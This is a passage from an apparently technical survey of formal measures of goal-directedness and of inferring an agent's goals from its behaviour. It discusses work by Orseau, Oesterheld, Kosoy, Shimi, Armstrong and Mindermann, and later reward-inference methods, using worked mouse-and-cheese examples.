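| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Choosing the class with the lower loss mostly matches intuition, including for the triangle that reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route. The result for the triangle that changed course depends on Orseau and colleagues' assumption that agents can switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. Without switching, the agents' loss is 132.9 bits and the triangle counts as a device.

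Orseau and colleagues say that "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-follower better than a desire to avoid walls does. That may be true, but avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the experiment didn't compare the two explanations and the wall-follower is weaker evidence than it looks. The random triangle gets a 0.92 probability of being a device, although uniform random prediction would have lost only 200 bits, less than either class lost. The calculation has no third option for systems that neither class explains, so a high probability of being a device doesn't mean that any device predicts the system well.

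The result for the table mouse depends heavily on which devices and agents the two classes include. Suppose the observer sets the mouse down ten times at each junction. Devices with a separate habit for each junction lose about 3,460 bits. Agents that want to reach some fixed place lose about 10,000, because the shortest route agrees with a random table only half the time. But if devices could react only to the last move and the cell ahead, as in the grid world, they would do little better than the agents. And if utility functions could reward following any table, the agents would lose only about 1,033 bits: 1,000 for the table, perhaps 20 for instructions to follow it, and 13 for the noise. The mouse would then count as an agent even though it has no goal, unless the devices could also include a program that contains the table.

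Orseau and colleagues describe a version that allows every computable device and weights each by 2^(−length). These devices include programs made up of a planner and a utility function. If the planner takes *c* bits, every agent can also be described as a device using only *c* more bits, so the odds in favour of "agent" cannot exceed about 2^*c*. Under this version, AlphaGo's network is no longer clearly an agent, because "search for the moves that win at Go" is also a short program, though one far too slow to run in practice.

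They suggest penalising devices for computing time, which rules out slow programs. But agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, so almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting each utility function by, for example, 2^(−2 × length). The observed behaviour gives no reason to multiply the length by 2 rather than by some other number.

### When one goal replaces many reflexes

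In the two-sided box, the goal and the reflex make the same predictions and take about the same number of bits to describe, say 20 each. The goal would score better only if it replaced several reflexes.

Suppose a mouse lives in a walled arena of 8 × 8 squares, with cheese in one of them. It can move in four directions. On each move it follows the shortest route to the cheese with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes one of the other three moves at random. On most squares the shortest route starts towards the smell of the cheese, but on some a wall forces a detour. On those squares, predicting a move towards the smell with probability 0.8 loses 2.63 bits more per visit than predicting with the true probabilities.

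The observer can describe this mouse in three ways. The first is to use the plain reflex, which takes 20 bits, and accept the losses. The second is to add an exception to the reflex for each detour square, using 6 bits to name the square and 2 to name the direction. The third is to use the goal, which requires 30 bits for a planner that finds shortest routes. The totals below assume ten visits to each detour square and leave out the bits that all three descriptions share.

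| Detour squares | Plain reflex | Reflex with exceptions | Goal with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 46 | 28 | 50 |
| 3 | 99 | 44 | 50 |
| 4 | 125 | 52 | 50 |
| 10 | 283 | 100 | 50 |

The goal gives the shortest description once there are four detour squares. With only one detour square, it never does, even if the mouse makes that detour a million times, because a single 8-bit exception covers every visit. The goal's advantage grows with the number of different habits it replaces, so repeating the same trial doesn't increase it.

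Following Orseau and colleagues, these totals don't count the bits needed to describe the planner's map. Recording whether a wall separates each of the arena's 112 pairs of neighbouring squares would add at most 112 bits. The goal would then need 18 detour squares, or fewer if the cheese moved.

### A goal as the purpose behind a choice

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) aims to apply preference utilitarianism, which says to satisfy preferences as far as possible, to a world that contains only cells and no agents. The cells change state according to a fixed rule, and a structure is a pattern of states in some finite group of them. Applying preference utilitarianism to this world requires working out what, if anything, each structure prefers. Oesterheld's utility functions assign numbers to entire histories of the world.

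For a structure *s* that exists at time *i*, the probability of a utility function *u* is

P(*u* | *s* at *i*) = P(*s* at *i* | *u*) · P(*u*) / P(*s* at *i*).

P(*u*) is the prior, which Oesterheld suggests making smaller for utility functions with longer descriptions. P(*s* at *i* | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise *u* would have put *s* at the place and time *i*. Dividing by P(*s* at *i*) makes the probabilities of the different utility functions add up to 1. Oesterheld accepts that a physical structure has no "true intentions" beyond its physical makeup, so he treats its goal as the purpose of an imaginary designer.

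This definition takes account of how easy a goal is to achieve. Entropy increases almost everywhere, whatever structure is present, so a designer who wanted more entropy would have had little reason to choose this structure over almost any other. The simplest alternative to any goal is a constant utility function, under which the designer chooses at random.

Suppose the designer is perfectly rational and chooses evenly among the best structures. Suppose also that one structure in 2⁵⁰ always finds the cheese, and that wanting cheese takes 20 bits to describe while indifference takes 5. The reflex mouse is then 2⁵⁰ times more likely under "wants cheese", but that goal's prior is 2¹⁵ times smaller, so the odds in its favour are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion to one. If the observer counts only the mouse's four deterministic policies, however, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the odds are about 8,000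 to one for indifference. Either way, a planning mouse that reached the cheese as reliably would give the same odds. A reflex isn't a utility function, so it isn't among the explanations being compared.

For the table mouse, indifference takes 5 bits and gives each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables an equal chance, which adds another 1,000 bits. "Follow this table" takes about 1,020 bits and predicts the table with certainty, so indifference has the lower total by about 15 bits. Oesterheld wants this result, since meaningless structures are supposed to get high probabilities only for constant utility functions. But the margin doesn't grow with the length of the table. It is the difference between the 20 bits for "follow" and the 5 for indifference, and a different language could reverse it.

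The definition of the likelihood is also incomplete, because philosophers disagree about what a rational agent would do. Oesterheld cites the dispute between causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates it by what it would be evidence for.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares the agent with every other policy that would do as well. The definition uses a prior ζ, which represents the agent's beliefs about how its environment will respond, and a utility function *U*. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if, for some ζ and *U*, every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as π's satisfies

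K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(*U*) + *g*.

K is Kolmogorov complexity. ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior, which includes every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is a divergence that measures how much the agent's beliefs, ζ, differ from ζ₀. For example, if doing as well as the agent takes at least 300 bits, the utility function takes 20 bits and the divergence is 80, then *g* is 300 − 20 − 80 = 200.

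π does as well as itself, so the condition applies to it, and K(*U*) + *g* can't be greater than K(π). A utility function that rewards exactly what π does has to contain a description of π, which makes K(*U*) about as large as K(π) and leaves almost nothing for *g*. The same goes for a function that rewards one recorded history, because a policy that replays the record is about as complex as the record. Such functions score close to zero, so Kosoy doesn't have to exclude them.

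Contrived beliefs are harder to exclude. An observer could say that the table mouse wants something simple and believes that any departure from its table leads to permanent disaster. Kosoy intends the divergence to penalize such beliefs as heavily as a contrived utility function. As written, though, the penalty depends only on how much weight the beliefs take away from ζ₀. Beliefs that give the disaster world a weight of 1,023/1,024 and leave the rest to ζ₀ incur a penalty of at most 10 bits, however long the table is. With these beliefs, the mouse could get a high score if it cares enough about the distant future.

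Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, presents a later version called the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM:

*g*(π) = max over *U* and *M* of [ min K(π′) − K(*U*, *M*) ].

Here *M* is a universal programming language, and the agent's beliefs are the Solomonoff prior for that language. K(*U*, *M*) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. The minimum is over all policies that do at least as well as π according to those beliefs. A language in which the disaster world has a short program must contain the table, so the table's full description length now counts toward K(*U*, *M*).

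A computable policy's score, *g*, can exceed the policy's complexity by at most a constant, and Kosoy interprets *g* as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the language used to measure complexity also changes *g* by at most a constant. A high score requires a simple goal that no simple policy can achieve as well, so both invented mice score about zero. The reflex takes no more bits to describe than the goal it serves. The table mouse's policy is complex, but a much simpler policy would do as well on any simple goal, and only a utility function that contains the table would require the table.

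A commenter on ADAM doubted that many agents meet this condition, because explicit optimisers are short programs. A program can search for a good policy for *U* and stop after a number of steps that is short to write down but too large for any computer to count to. The program's complexity is then little more than K(*U*), so *g* stays small even for policies that pursue *U* extremely well. The same problem limits the odds for agents against computable devices. Kosoy accepts the point and expects the version with unlimited computing to be only a toy model.

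An earlier variant also penalizes computation. It replaces K with a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of a program that builds the policy, the time and memory the program needs to build it, and the time and memory needed to run the result. It uses the logarithm of each time, as Levin's measure does. The observer has to choose the weights.

Kosoy has also adapted the measure to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework in which hypotheses describe the universe without giving any agent a special place in it, and imply which programs it runs. There,

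*g* = −log₂ P(a random policy would do at least as well as the agent),

where simpler policies are more likely. For a fixed goal, this is Yudkowsky's optimisation power with policies in place of outcomes. Each utility function then gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K(*U*)) divided by that same probability. If one random policy in 2⁵⁰ finds the cheese as reliably as the mouse, "wants cheese" beats indifference by 2³⁵ to one, the same odds as in the example for Oesterheld's formula. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes combining the framework with ADAM to make an "agent detector", which would take a hypothesis about the universe and return the agents in it.

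In some versions, a policy also includes the computations an agent chooses to run. A planning mouse and a reflex mouse would then have different policies even if they always moved the same way. But an observer can't learn about those computations just by watching the mice move.

A high *g* doesn't identify a unique goal either. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the functions must agree near any possible history, up to rescaling and shifting. Readers found counterexamples, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture fails as stated, because changing the utilities of histories that follow an action the agent never takes can leave the same policy best.

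### Shimi's focus

In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi gives each goal several numbers, together called its focus. The observer tests the agent, which is a program, in a finite set of environments. A goal specifies which states to reach in each environment, and the shortest program for the goal must be shorter than the shortest program for the agent. Shimi adds this limit to exclude goals that run the agent's program and use wherever it ends up as the target.

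The four numbers are:

- complexity, the length of the shortest program for the goal;
- generalisation, how often the agent reaches the goal across environments and starting points, minus a correction for how quickly random moves would reach it;
- efficiency, the number of steps an optimal policy needs, divided by the number the agent takes;
- explainability, how close the agent's actions come to the ones that a policy trained on the goal would value most.

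The observer also finds how often a simple mechanical model predicts the agent's action, and compares this with the goal's explainability.

For a reflex mouse that never errs, "reach the cheese" has perfect efficiency and explainability, but "step towards the smell" also predicts every move, so the comparison is a tie. The limit may also exclude the goal before the two are compared. A 20-bit goal is excluded if the reflex takes 19 bits but allowed if it takes 21, and a small change in the description language could make that difference.

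The limit is too loose for the table mouse. Suppose the table always leads the mouse into one of 40 junctions, where it circles forever. Naming a junction takes about 10 bits, so "be at one of these 40 junctions" takes about 400 bits, well under the table's 1,000. The mouse reaches this goal from every starting point. Only the correction for random moves counts against the goal. It measures how long random moves take to reach the goal with some chosen probability, and Shimi doesn't know how to choose that probability.

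The explainability formula has a more basic fault, which John Wentworth pointed out in a comment. At each step, the error is

(value of the best action − value of the chosen action) / value of the best action.

If the best action is worth 1 and the chosen one 0.5, the error is 0.5. Adding 9 to both values reduces it to 0.05, though the preferences are the same. The problem is worse with Shimi's reward, which is −1 for every step before the goal. This makes the values negative, so the formula gives a wrong turn a negative error. Wentworth objects more broadly that if several formulas fit an intuition equally well but give different answers, the intuition isn't yet clear enough to measure. Shimi later agreed.

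### What each definition leaves open

In their general form, all four proposals depend on the choice of language because they use description lengths. Orseau and colleagues avoid this in the grid world by listing goals and contexts by hand, but the result then depends on those lists. The proposals differ more in their other choices.

| Proposal | Prior | Planner | What competes with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
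| Orseau and colleagues | Even odds for agents and devices, then weights within each class | Epsilon-greedy, averaged over ε | Devices that react to chosen inputs |
| Oesterheld | Simpler utility functions are likelier | Any "approximately rational" chooser | Other utility functions, including constant ones |
| Kosoy | The beliefs that give the highest score, minus their cost | None, since policies compete on expected utility | Every policy that does at least as well |
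| Shimi | Equal chances for starting states | A trained policy that beats random choice by some margin | A mechanical model of limited length |

The choice of competitor probably matters most for the reflex mouse. Only Orseau and colleagues and Shimi compare the goal directly with a reflex, and both comparisons can end in a tie. More recent measures often leave out this comparison. A reflex mouse that always reached the cheese would get a perfect 1 on Everitt and colleagues' 2025 score, because it gets all the cheese it could.

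The intervention tests in *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, from 2026, could break the tie between the planning mouse and the reflex mouse. Suppose the planning mouse remembers where the cheese is and the reflex mouse has no such memory. An experimenter who could alter that memory should be able to send the planning mouse to the wrong side of the box, even with the smell unchanged.

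## When the goal and the planner are both unknown

MEG assumes a Boltzmann planner, and Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices assumes an epsilon-greedy one. An observer who doesn't assume a planner has to infer both the planner and the goal from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They also argue that preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't help.

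### Any reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. Watching the agent for longer would therefore add nothing. The observer then has to decompose the policy into a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) is the policy. Every pair that meets this condition is compatible with the policy and predicts the agent perfectly, so a predictive score can't distinguish between them.

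The paper deals with deterministic policies, so suppose the mouse errs on a fixed schedule. It goes towards the cheese except on trials whose number ends in 4 or 7, so it finds the cheese 80% of the time.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. The mouse's schedule is therefore compatible with wanting cheese, wanting to be on the left, or wanting to meet a cat. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce the policy does so for some reward function.

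The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change the preferences it represents, and an observer can resolve some of the others by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. But if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, more environments don't necessarily help, because an unknown planner can account for the behaviour in all of them.

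Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy and say nothing sensible about what the agent wants. These are degenerate pairs.

- The indifferent planner returns the policy whatever the reward function is, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other.
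- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other.

The third pair is the second with both parts negated. Negating both parts of any compatible pair gives another compatible pair, because a planner that pursues the opposite of the goal it is given behaves like the original planner when that goal is also reversed. The mouse's behavior therefore has at least five explanations.

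| Pair | What the mouse wants | How it chooses | Mistakes in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Cheese | Takes the best move, except on trials ending in 4 or 7 | 2 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows its schedule regardless | 0 |
| Greedy | To follow its schedule | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | To break its schedule | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | 10 |
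| Sensible, negated | To avoid cheese | Takes the worst move, except on trials ending in 4 or 7 | 8 |

If the mouse never went the wrong way, the greedy pair would be sensible. Its reward function would give 1 for going to the cheese and 0 for going away, which expresses a preference for cheese. The pair becomes odd only when the agent errs, because it treats every error as something the agent wanted. For a mouse that errs at random, pairing the policy-copying utility function with a Boltzmann planner does the same.

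### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose someone wants to help the mouse and has to guess its reward function. The helper's regret is the reward that the best possible policy would have obtained, minus what the helper's policy obtains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

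max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

In other words, some reward function makes the helper's policy at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make.

Comparing a reward function *R* with its negative shows why. The best policy for −*R* is the worst policy for *R*, so the helper's regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to the gap between the best and worst results under *R*. At least one of them must be half that gap or more. Choosing the *R* with the largest gap gives the bound.

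For example, a helper opens one of two doors for the mouse, one of which has cheese behind it. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper that always opens the cheese door has a regret of 2 if the mouse hates cheese. A helper that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 whether the mouse loves or hates cheese, and no policy can guarantee less.

In the reviews of the paper published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer objected that this result was hardly new, because the 2017 theorem already covered it, and advised more emphasis on simplicity. Simplicity is the interesting part, because the bound shows only that a harmful reward function exists. An observer with good reason to think that mice rarely hate cheese can still reasonably open the cheese door.

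### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

Observers usually escape theorems of this kind by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, and show that the degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest pair available. The argument uses six basic operations:

1. apply a planner to a reward function, which gives a policy;
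2. turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it;
3. turn a policy into the reward function for following it;
4. attach the zero reward function to a planner;
5. attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
6. negate both parts of a pair.

Each operation should be short in any ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that finds the available action with the highest reward.

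Suppose the shortest program for the simplest pair compatible with the policy has 1,000 bits. A longer program can generate this pair and then carry out operations 1, 2 and 4 to produce the indifferent pair. Operations 1, 3 and 5 instead produce the greedy pair, and adding operation 6 to those produces the anti-greedy pair. If each set of extra instructions takes at most 30 bits, all three degenerate pairs have a complexity of at most 1,030 bits, which is within 30 bits of the minimum.

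Operation 6 also shows that a pair and its negation have nearly the same complexity, because negating a pair adds at most a few bits and negating it again restores the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if none of these constructions adds more than *c* bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest compatible pair, and that every compatible pair is within *c* bits of its negation. The proofs are sound but follow almost directly from the definition. The claim that *c* is small in ordinary languages is informal but hard to doubt, though *c* can be large in a language designed to favour the sensible pair.

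Two pairs can be close in complexity and still differ greatly in probability. If the sensible pair were the simplest and a degenerate pair took 30 more bits to describe, the odds would favour the sensible pair by about a billion to one. So the two propositions don't by themselves show that an observer who prefers simplicity will choose a degenerate pair.

Negation is harder to rule out because it may take very few bits. If it adds 5 bits to the sensible pair, the odds against "it hates cheese and chooses badly" are only 32 to 1, and further observation of the mouse can't improve them. The negated pair could even be shorter. A planner that maximizes a reward and one that minimizes the negative of that reward choose the same actions, and which is shorter to write depends on the language.

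### Is the sensible pair more complex?

To show that simplicity misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann must also assume that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one. They call a pair sensible if it agrees with human judgements about who is being rational. They offer this assumption as an informal conjecture because formally defining a sensible pair would come close to solving the whole problem.

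Their first argument is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair has to imply how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, anyone who has both the planner and the reward function can calculate the person's regret in every situation. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, which imply that the person is never wrong or always wrong, but a sensible pair contains a long and detailed list of errors.

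A complex pair of goal and planner might still be easy to derive from the policy, so the second argument is that people must add information of their own when they judge behaviour. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about what is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say about their own values. How someone divides behaviour into a goal and a planner therefore reflects that person as well as the agent.

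The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without agreeing on one.

The version submitted to the conference tried to prove the premise by assuming that something computed from the sensible pair takes more than 5*C* bits to add to a description of the policy, where *C* is a constant that bounds several other bit counts. The same reviewer called this a strong assumption and suspected that the 5 was chosen to make the proof work. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. The premise is still the weakest part of the argument.

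### Adding a charge for computing time

Penalizing computing time does little to rule out the degenerate pairs. The indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so the penalty doesn't affect it. The greedy pair is slower, because the planner has to check the reward of every action, and each check means running the policy again. With four available moves, it runs the policy four times, which adds about 2 bits under Levin's logarithmic penalty.

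Armstrong and Mindermann remove most of this penalty by giving the planner the source code of the reward function. The planner first checks whether the code has the form "1 for whatever this policy does, 0 otherwise", and if so, runs the policy once and copies its action. They only sketch the proof, but the method works even if the observer penalizes the running time itself instead of its logarithm.

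Limiting the complexity of one component doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two components to be about equally complex excludes both pairs, but a mixture of them can still meet the requirement. For example, the mouse could be indifferent when the cheese is on the left and greedy for its own schedule when the cheese is on the right. All these arguments concern how close degenerate pairs are to the minimum complexity, so they don't show that the sensible pair is far from it.

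### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but sees no good argument that the sensible pair is more complex than they are. The sensible pair might be the simplest way to generate the policy, a possibility he calls the Occam sufficiency hypothesis. The indifferent planner has to contain some program for the policy. If the shortest such program works out what an agent with the sensible goal and planner would do, then the degenerate pair contains the sensible one, and an observer who goes through pairs from shortest to longest would find the sensible pair first.

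Kokotajlo replies to each of the three arguments. A sensible pair of goal and planner can be very complex and still be the simplest available, because human behaviour is complex too. The pair does contain more information than the policy, but so does every other way of generating the policy. The failure to find a simple rule so far is weak evidence that none exists, since physicists haven't finished their work either.

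Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the agent. In the walled arena with ten detour squares, not counting the map, the cheese goal and its planner took 50 bits to describe, while a reflex with exceptions took 100. The sensible pair is therefore the shortest known description, and an indifferent planner that contained it might take 55 bits. In the two-sided box, a 20-bit reflex produces the same moves as the 50-bit description that includes the goal, so an indifferent planner that contains the reflex is simpler. It is not known whether the hypothesis holds for people. Armstrong and Mindermann write that a reward function is usually a much more succinct description of a task than the policy, especially where planning matters. This favours Kokotajlo's hypothesis, although the comparison leaves out the length of the planner.

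Armstrong agreed that the first half of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second. He defended the second half by comparing descriptions to compressed files. A file that unpacks into the policy and a large, detailed account of the agent's biases has to be larger than one that unpacks into the policy alone, unless the biases follow from the policy in some simple way. Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, because if his hypothesis is true, the biases do follow from the shortest description of the policy. Armstrong allowed that they might, but said that the claim needs support and that the lack of any known simple derivation is evidence against it.

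That evidence is weak. If the hypothesis is true, one short rule for finding the biases is to search for the shortest program that produces the behaviour and read off its parts. But Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so nobody can count on completing that search. People could look for a usable derivation for thousands of years and fail even though a short rule exists.

A commenter argued instead that if there are *N* decompositions of about the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1/*N*, or almost zero. Kokotajlo objected that decompositions of similar complexity can still differ in length. A rival made by adding a pointless twist to the correct pair is longer than the correct pair, so the search reaches the correct pair before the rival. This is a good answer if the rivals are all twisted versions of the correct pair and the observer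 picks the shortest pair. It is weaker if the observer weighs all the pairs, because a thousand rivals that are each 5 bits longer would together outweigh the correct pair by 31 to 1.

Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis. He suspects the shortest program for a person's behaviour would have many parts, and people would have to argue about which ones count as the goal. He also worries that the shortest program could be something bizarre, such as one that simulates another universe whose inhabitants have written out the person's policy in giant letters. Penalizing programs for computing time might exclude that, though he isn't sure it would single out the sensible pair of planner and goal.

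### Laws of physics and the uses of a decomposition

Kokotajlo's other objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists describe events with initial conditions and laws that act on those conditions, and this decomposition has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions might be empty and the laws might state that exactly the observed events happen, or the initial conditions might list every event and the laws might do nothing. Both versions are nearly as simple as the simplest description of the events. If such constructions show that Occam's razor isn't enough to infer preferences, they should also show that it isn't enough to infer physical laws.

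Armstrong replied that the two tasks are different. Physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances, which corresponds to finding the agent's policy. Splitting the policy into a planner and a goal is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their task, but an observer of people would still have to decide how to split the policy.

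A commenter argued that an observer can predict behaviour without decomposing it into a planner and a reward function, but needs the decomposition to answer counterfactual questions. Kokotajlo used this in his own defence, replying that physicists also ask counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if someone had posted the launch codes for nuclear weapons on the internet. Laws that merely state what happened would imply that posting the codes would have made no difference. The commenter agreed that choosing laws only by simplicity and fit could go wrong in this way, but expected physics to work by simple laws that apply whatever the starting conditions. They would be astonished, however, if human behaviour came from a reward function in the head. Another commenter added that physicists see the laws act on new conditions at every moment, while an observer of a person sees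 only one policy and never sees the reward function.

These replies weaken the analogy, but there are two kinds of counterfactual question. The policy specifies what the mouse would do if the cheese were on the other side, but not what it would do if it stopped making mistakes or stopped wanting cheese, because those questions change either the planner or the goal and keep the other fixed. The pairs in the table imply different answers to those questions. Without mistakes, a mouse that wants cheese would find it every time, and a mouse that wants to avoid cheese would never go near it.

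The same difficulty arises when someone changes the agent. Suppose a drug makes the mouse run away from cheese. The mouse may still choose well but now want to flee, or it may still want cheese but the drug has damaged its ability to act on that desire. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, but only the second implies that the drug harms the mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann use a formal version of this case to describe manipulation, from misleading advertisements to brain surgery.

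Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the standard form of the problem of inferring rewards in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to infer rewards both to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that act successfully. To build a machine that does better than its human teacher, a programmer needs to know which of the teacher's moves were mistakes.

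Armstrong says that splitting an agent into a planner and a goal is essentially Dennett's intentional strategy, and doesn't consider the split a natural fact about the world. Dennett justifies that strategy by its predictive success, but the rival planner-goal pairs here predict equally well, so predictive success gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share prior beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong thinks that separating a person's goals from their planning feels simple because people can't help inferring what others are thinking, but that writing a program to do this would be very hard.

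One commenter suggested using what people say about themselves. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising" seems to be reporting both a goal and a failure to pursue it. Armstrong answered that speaking is also behaviour. To use the sentence as evidence, an observer has to make a modest assumption about the planner, namely that the speaker is sincere and knows their own mind.

Looking inside the agent also requires interpretation. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She might want to win money and judge by the cards, which make it unlikely that Bob is ahead. Or she might want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge by his confidence, which suggests he is ahead. An observer who could read Alice's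 program would see which estimate it uses, and whether it calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below a half. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program with helpful labels.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, try to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

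One approach is to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to identify the goal, because a perfect optimiser and a perfect minimiser with the opposite goal still behave identically in all of them. The approach therefore needs a further assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

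Suppose the observer knows that the mouse likes cheese and sees it go to the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse evidently picks the better option four times in five. If it then goes towards an unfamiliar pellet only 20% of the time, the observer can conclude that it dislikes the pellet. Without the cheese trials, the mouse's behaviour would be equally consistent with liking the pellet and picking the worse option four times in five. Assuming that the mouse is close to optimal would also rule out this second explanation, but that assumption would mislead an observer about the wasp that keeps flying into traps.

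Shah and colleagues model the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When the rewards for some tasks are known, they first train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the unknown rewards until its output matches the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. When no rewards are known, they learn the planner and the rewards together and push the planner towards optimality.

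The simulated people in these tests moved around a grid of rewards and penalties. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some gave in to temptation, like people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but take the $100 once the 30 days have passed. Learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network is an inaccurate planner, and this inaccuracy worsened the results far more than learning improved them, even when some rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. The assumptions can in principle break the tie between explanations that fit the behavior equally well, but in 2019 the method wasn't good enough to benefit from this.

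A known bias can help an observer infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The observer therefore learns more from the optimist, provided they know about the optimism.

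In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) don't model the planner. They train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples in which the reward behind the behaviour is known. The behaviour can include gestures, which indicate a goal without achieving it. They prove that, with enough data, the method makes the best possible predictions for the kind of behaviour it was trained on. On the benchmark from Shah and colleagues' study, it came close to the highest achievable performance, which suggests that the earlier difficulty lay mainly in using a neural network as a planner. It also did well on simulated robot tasks such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

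The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same source as the training data. Suppose nine in ten mice in the training data approach what they like and flee from what they dislike, the rest do the opposite, and the mice like and dislike objects equally often. If liking counts as 1 and disliking as −1, the best prediction for an object that a new mouse approaches is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the new mouse comes from a population that always does the opposite, the prediction has the wrong sign, and the observer can't tell this from the mouse's behaviour.

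Schwarzer and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and use the known rewards to get around it. They must now assume that the reward labels are correct. An experimenter can tell a person or a robot what to do, but the label is correct only if the person or robot is trying to do it.

Other recent methods specify more of the planner in advance. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) aims to learn a task from a few demonstrations by comparing what the demonstrator did with what else they could rationally have done. For example, a mouse's detour on the way to the cheese suggests that it wants to avoid something, but only if a shorter path is open. The comparison works only if the observer uses the right planner to generate the alternatives.

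*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes assumptions about beliefs instead. It models what a human evaluator thinks an AI system has done and defines the ambiguity that remains about the evaluator's values once their judgements are known. For example, if an evaluator always believes that a mouse gets cheese and warmth together, their scores reveal the combined value of the two but not the value of each.

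*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for people who overlook some features of a task when they demonstrate it to a robot. The robot works out which features its teacher may have neglected and asks for new demonstrations in which the teacher pays attention to them. It assumes the goal stays the same but uses separate rationality parameters for the two sets of demonstrations, with a high β for the features it asked about and a low β for the rest.

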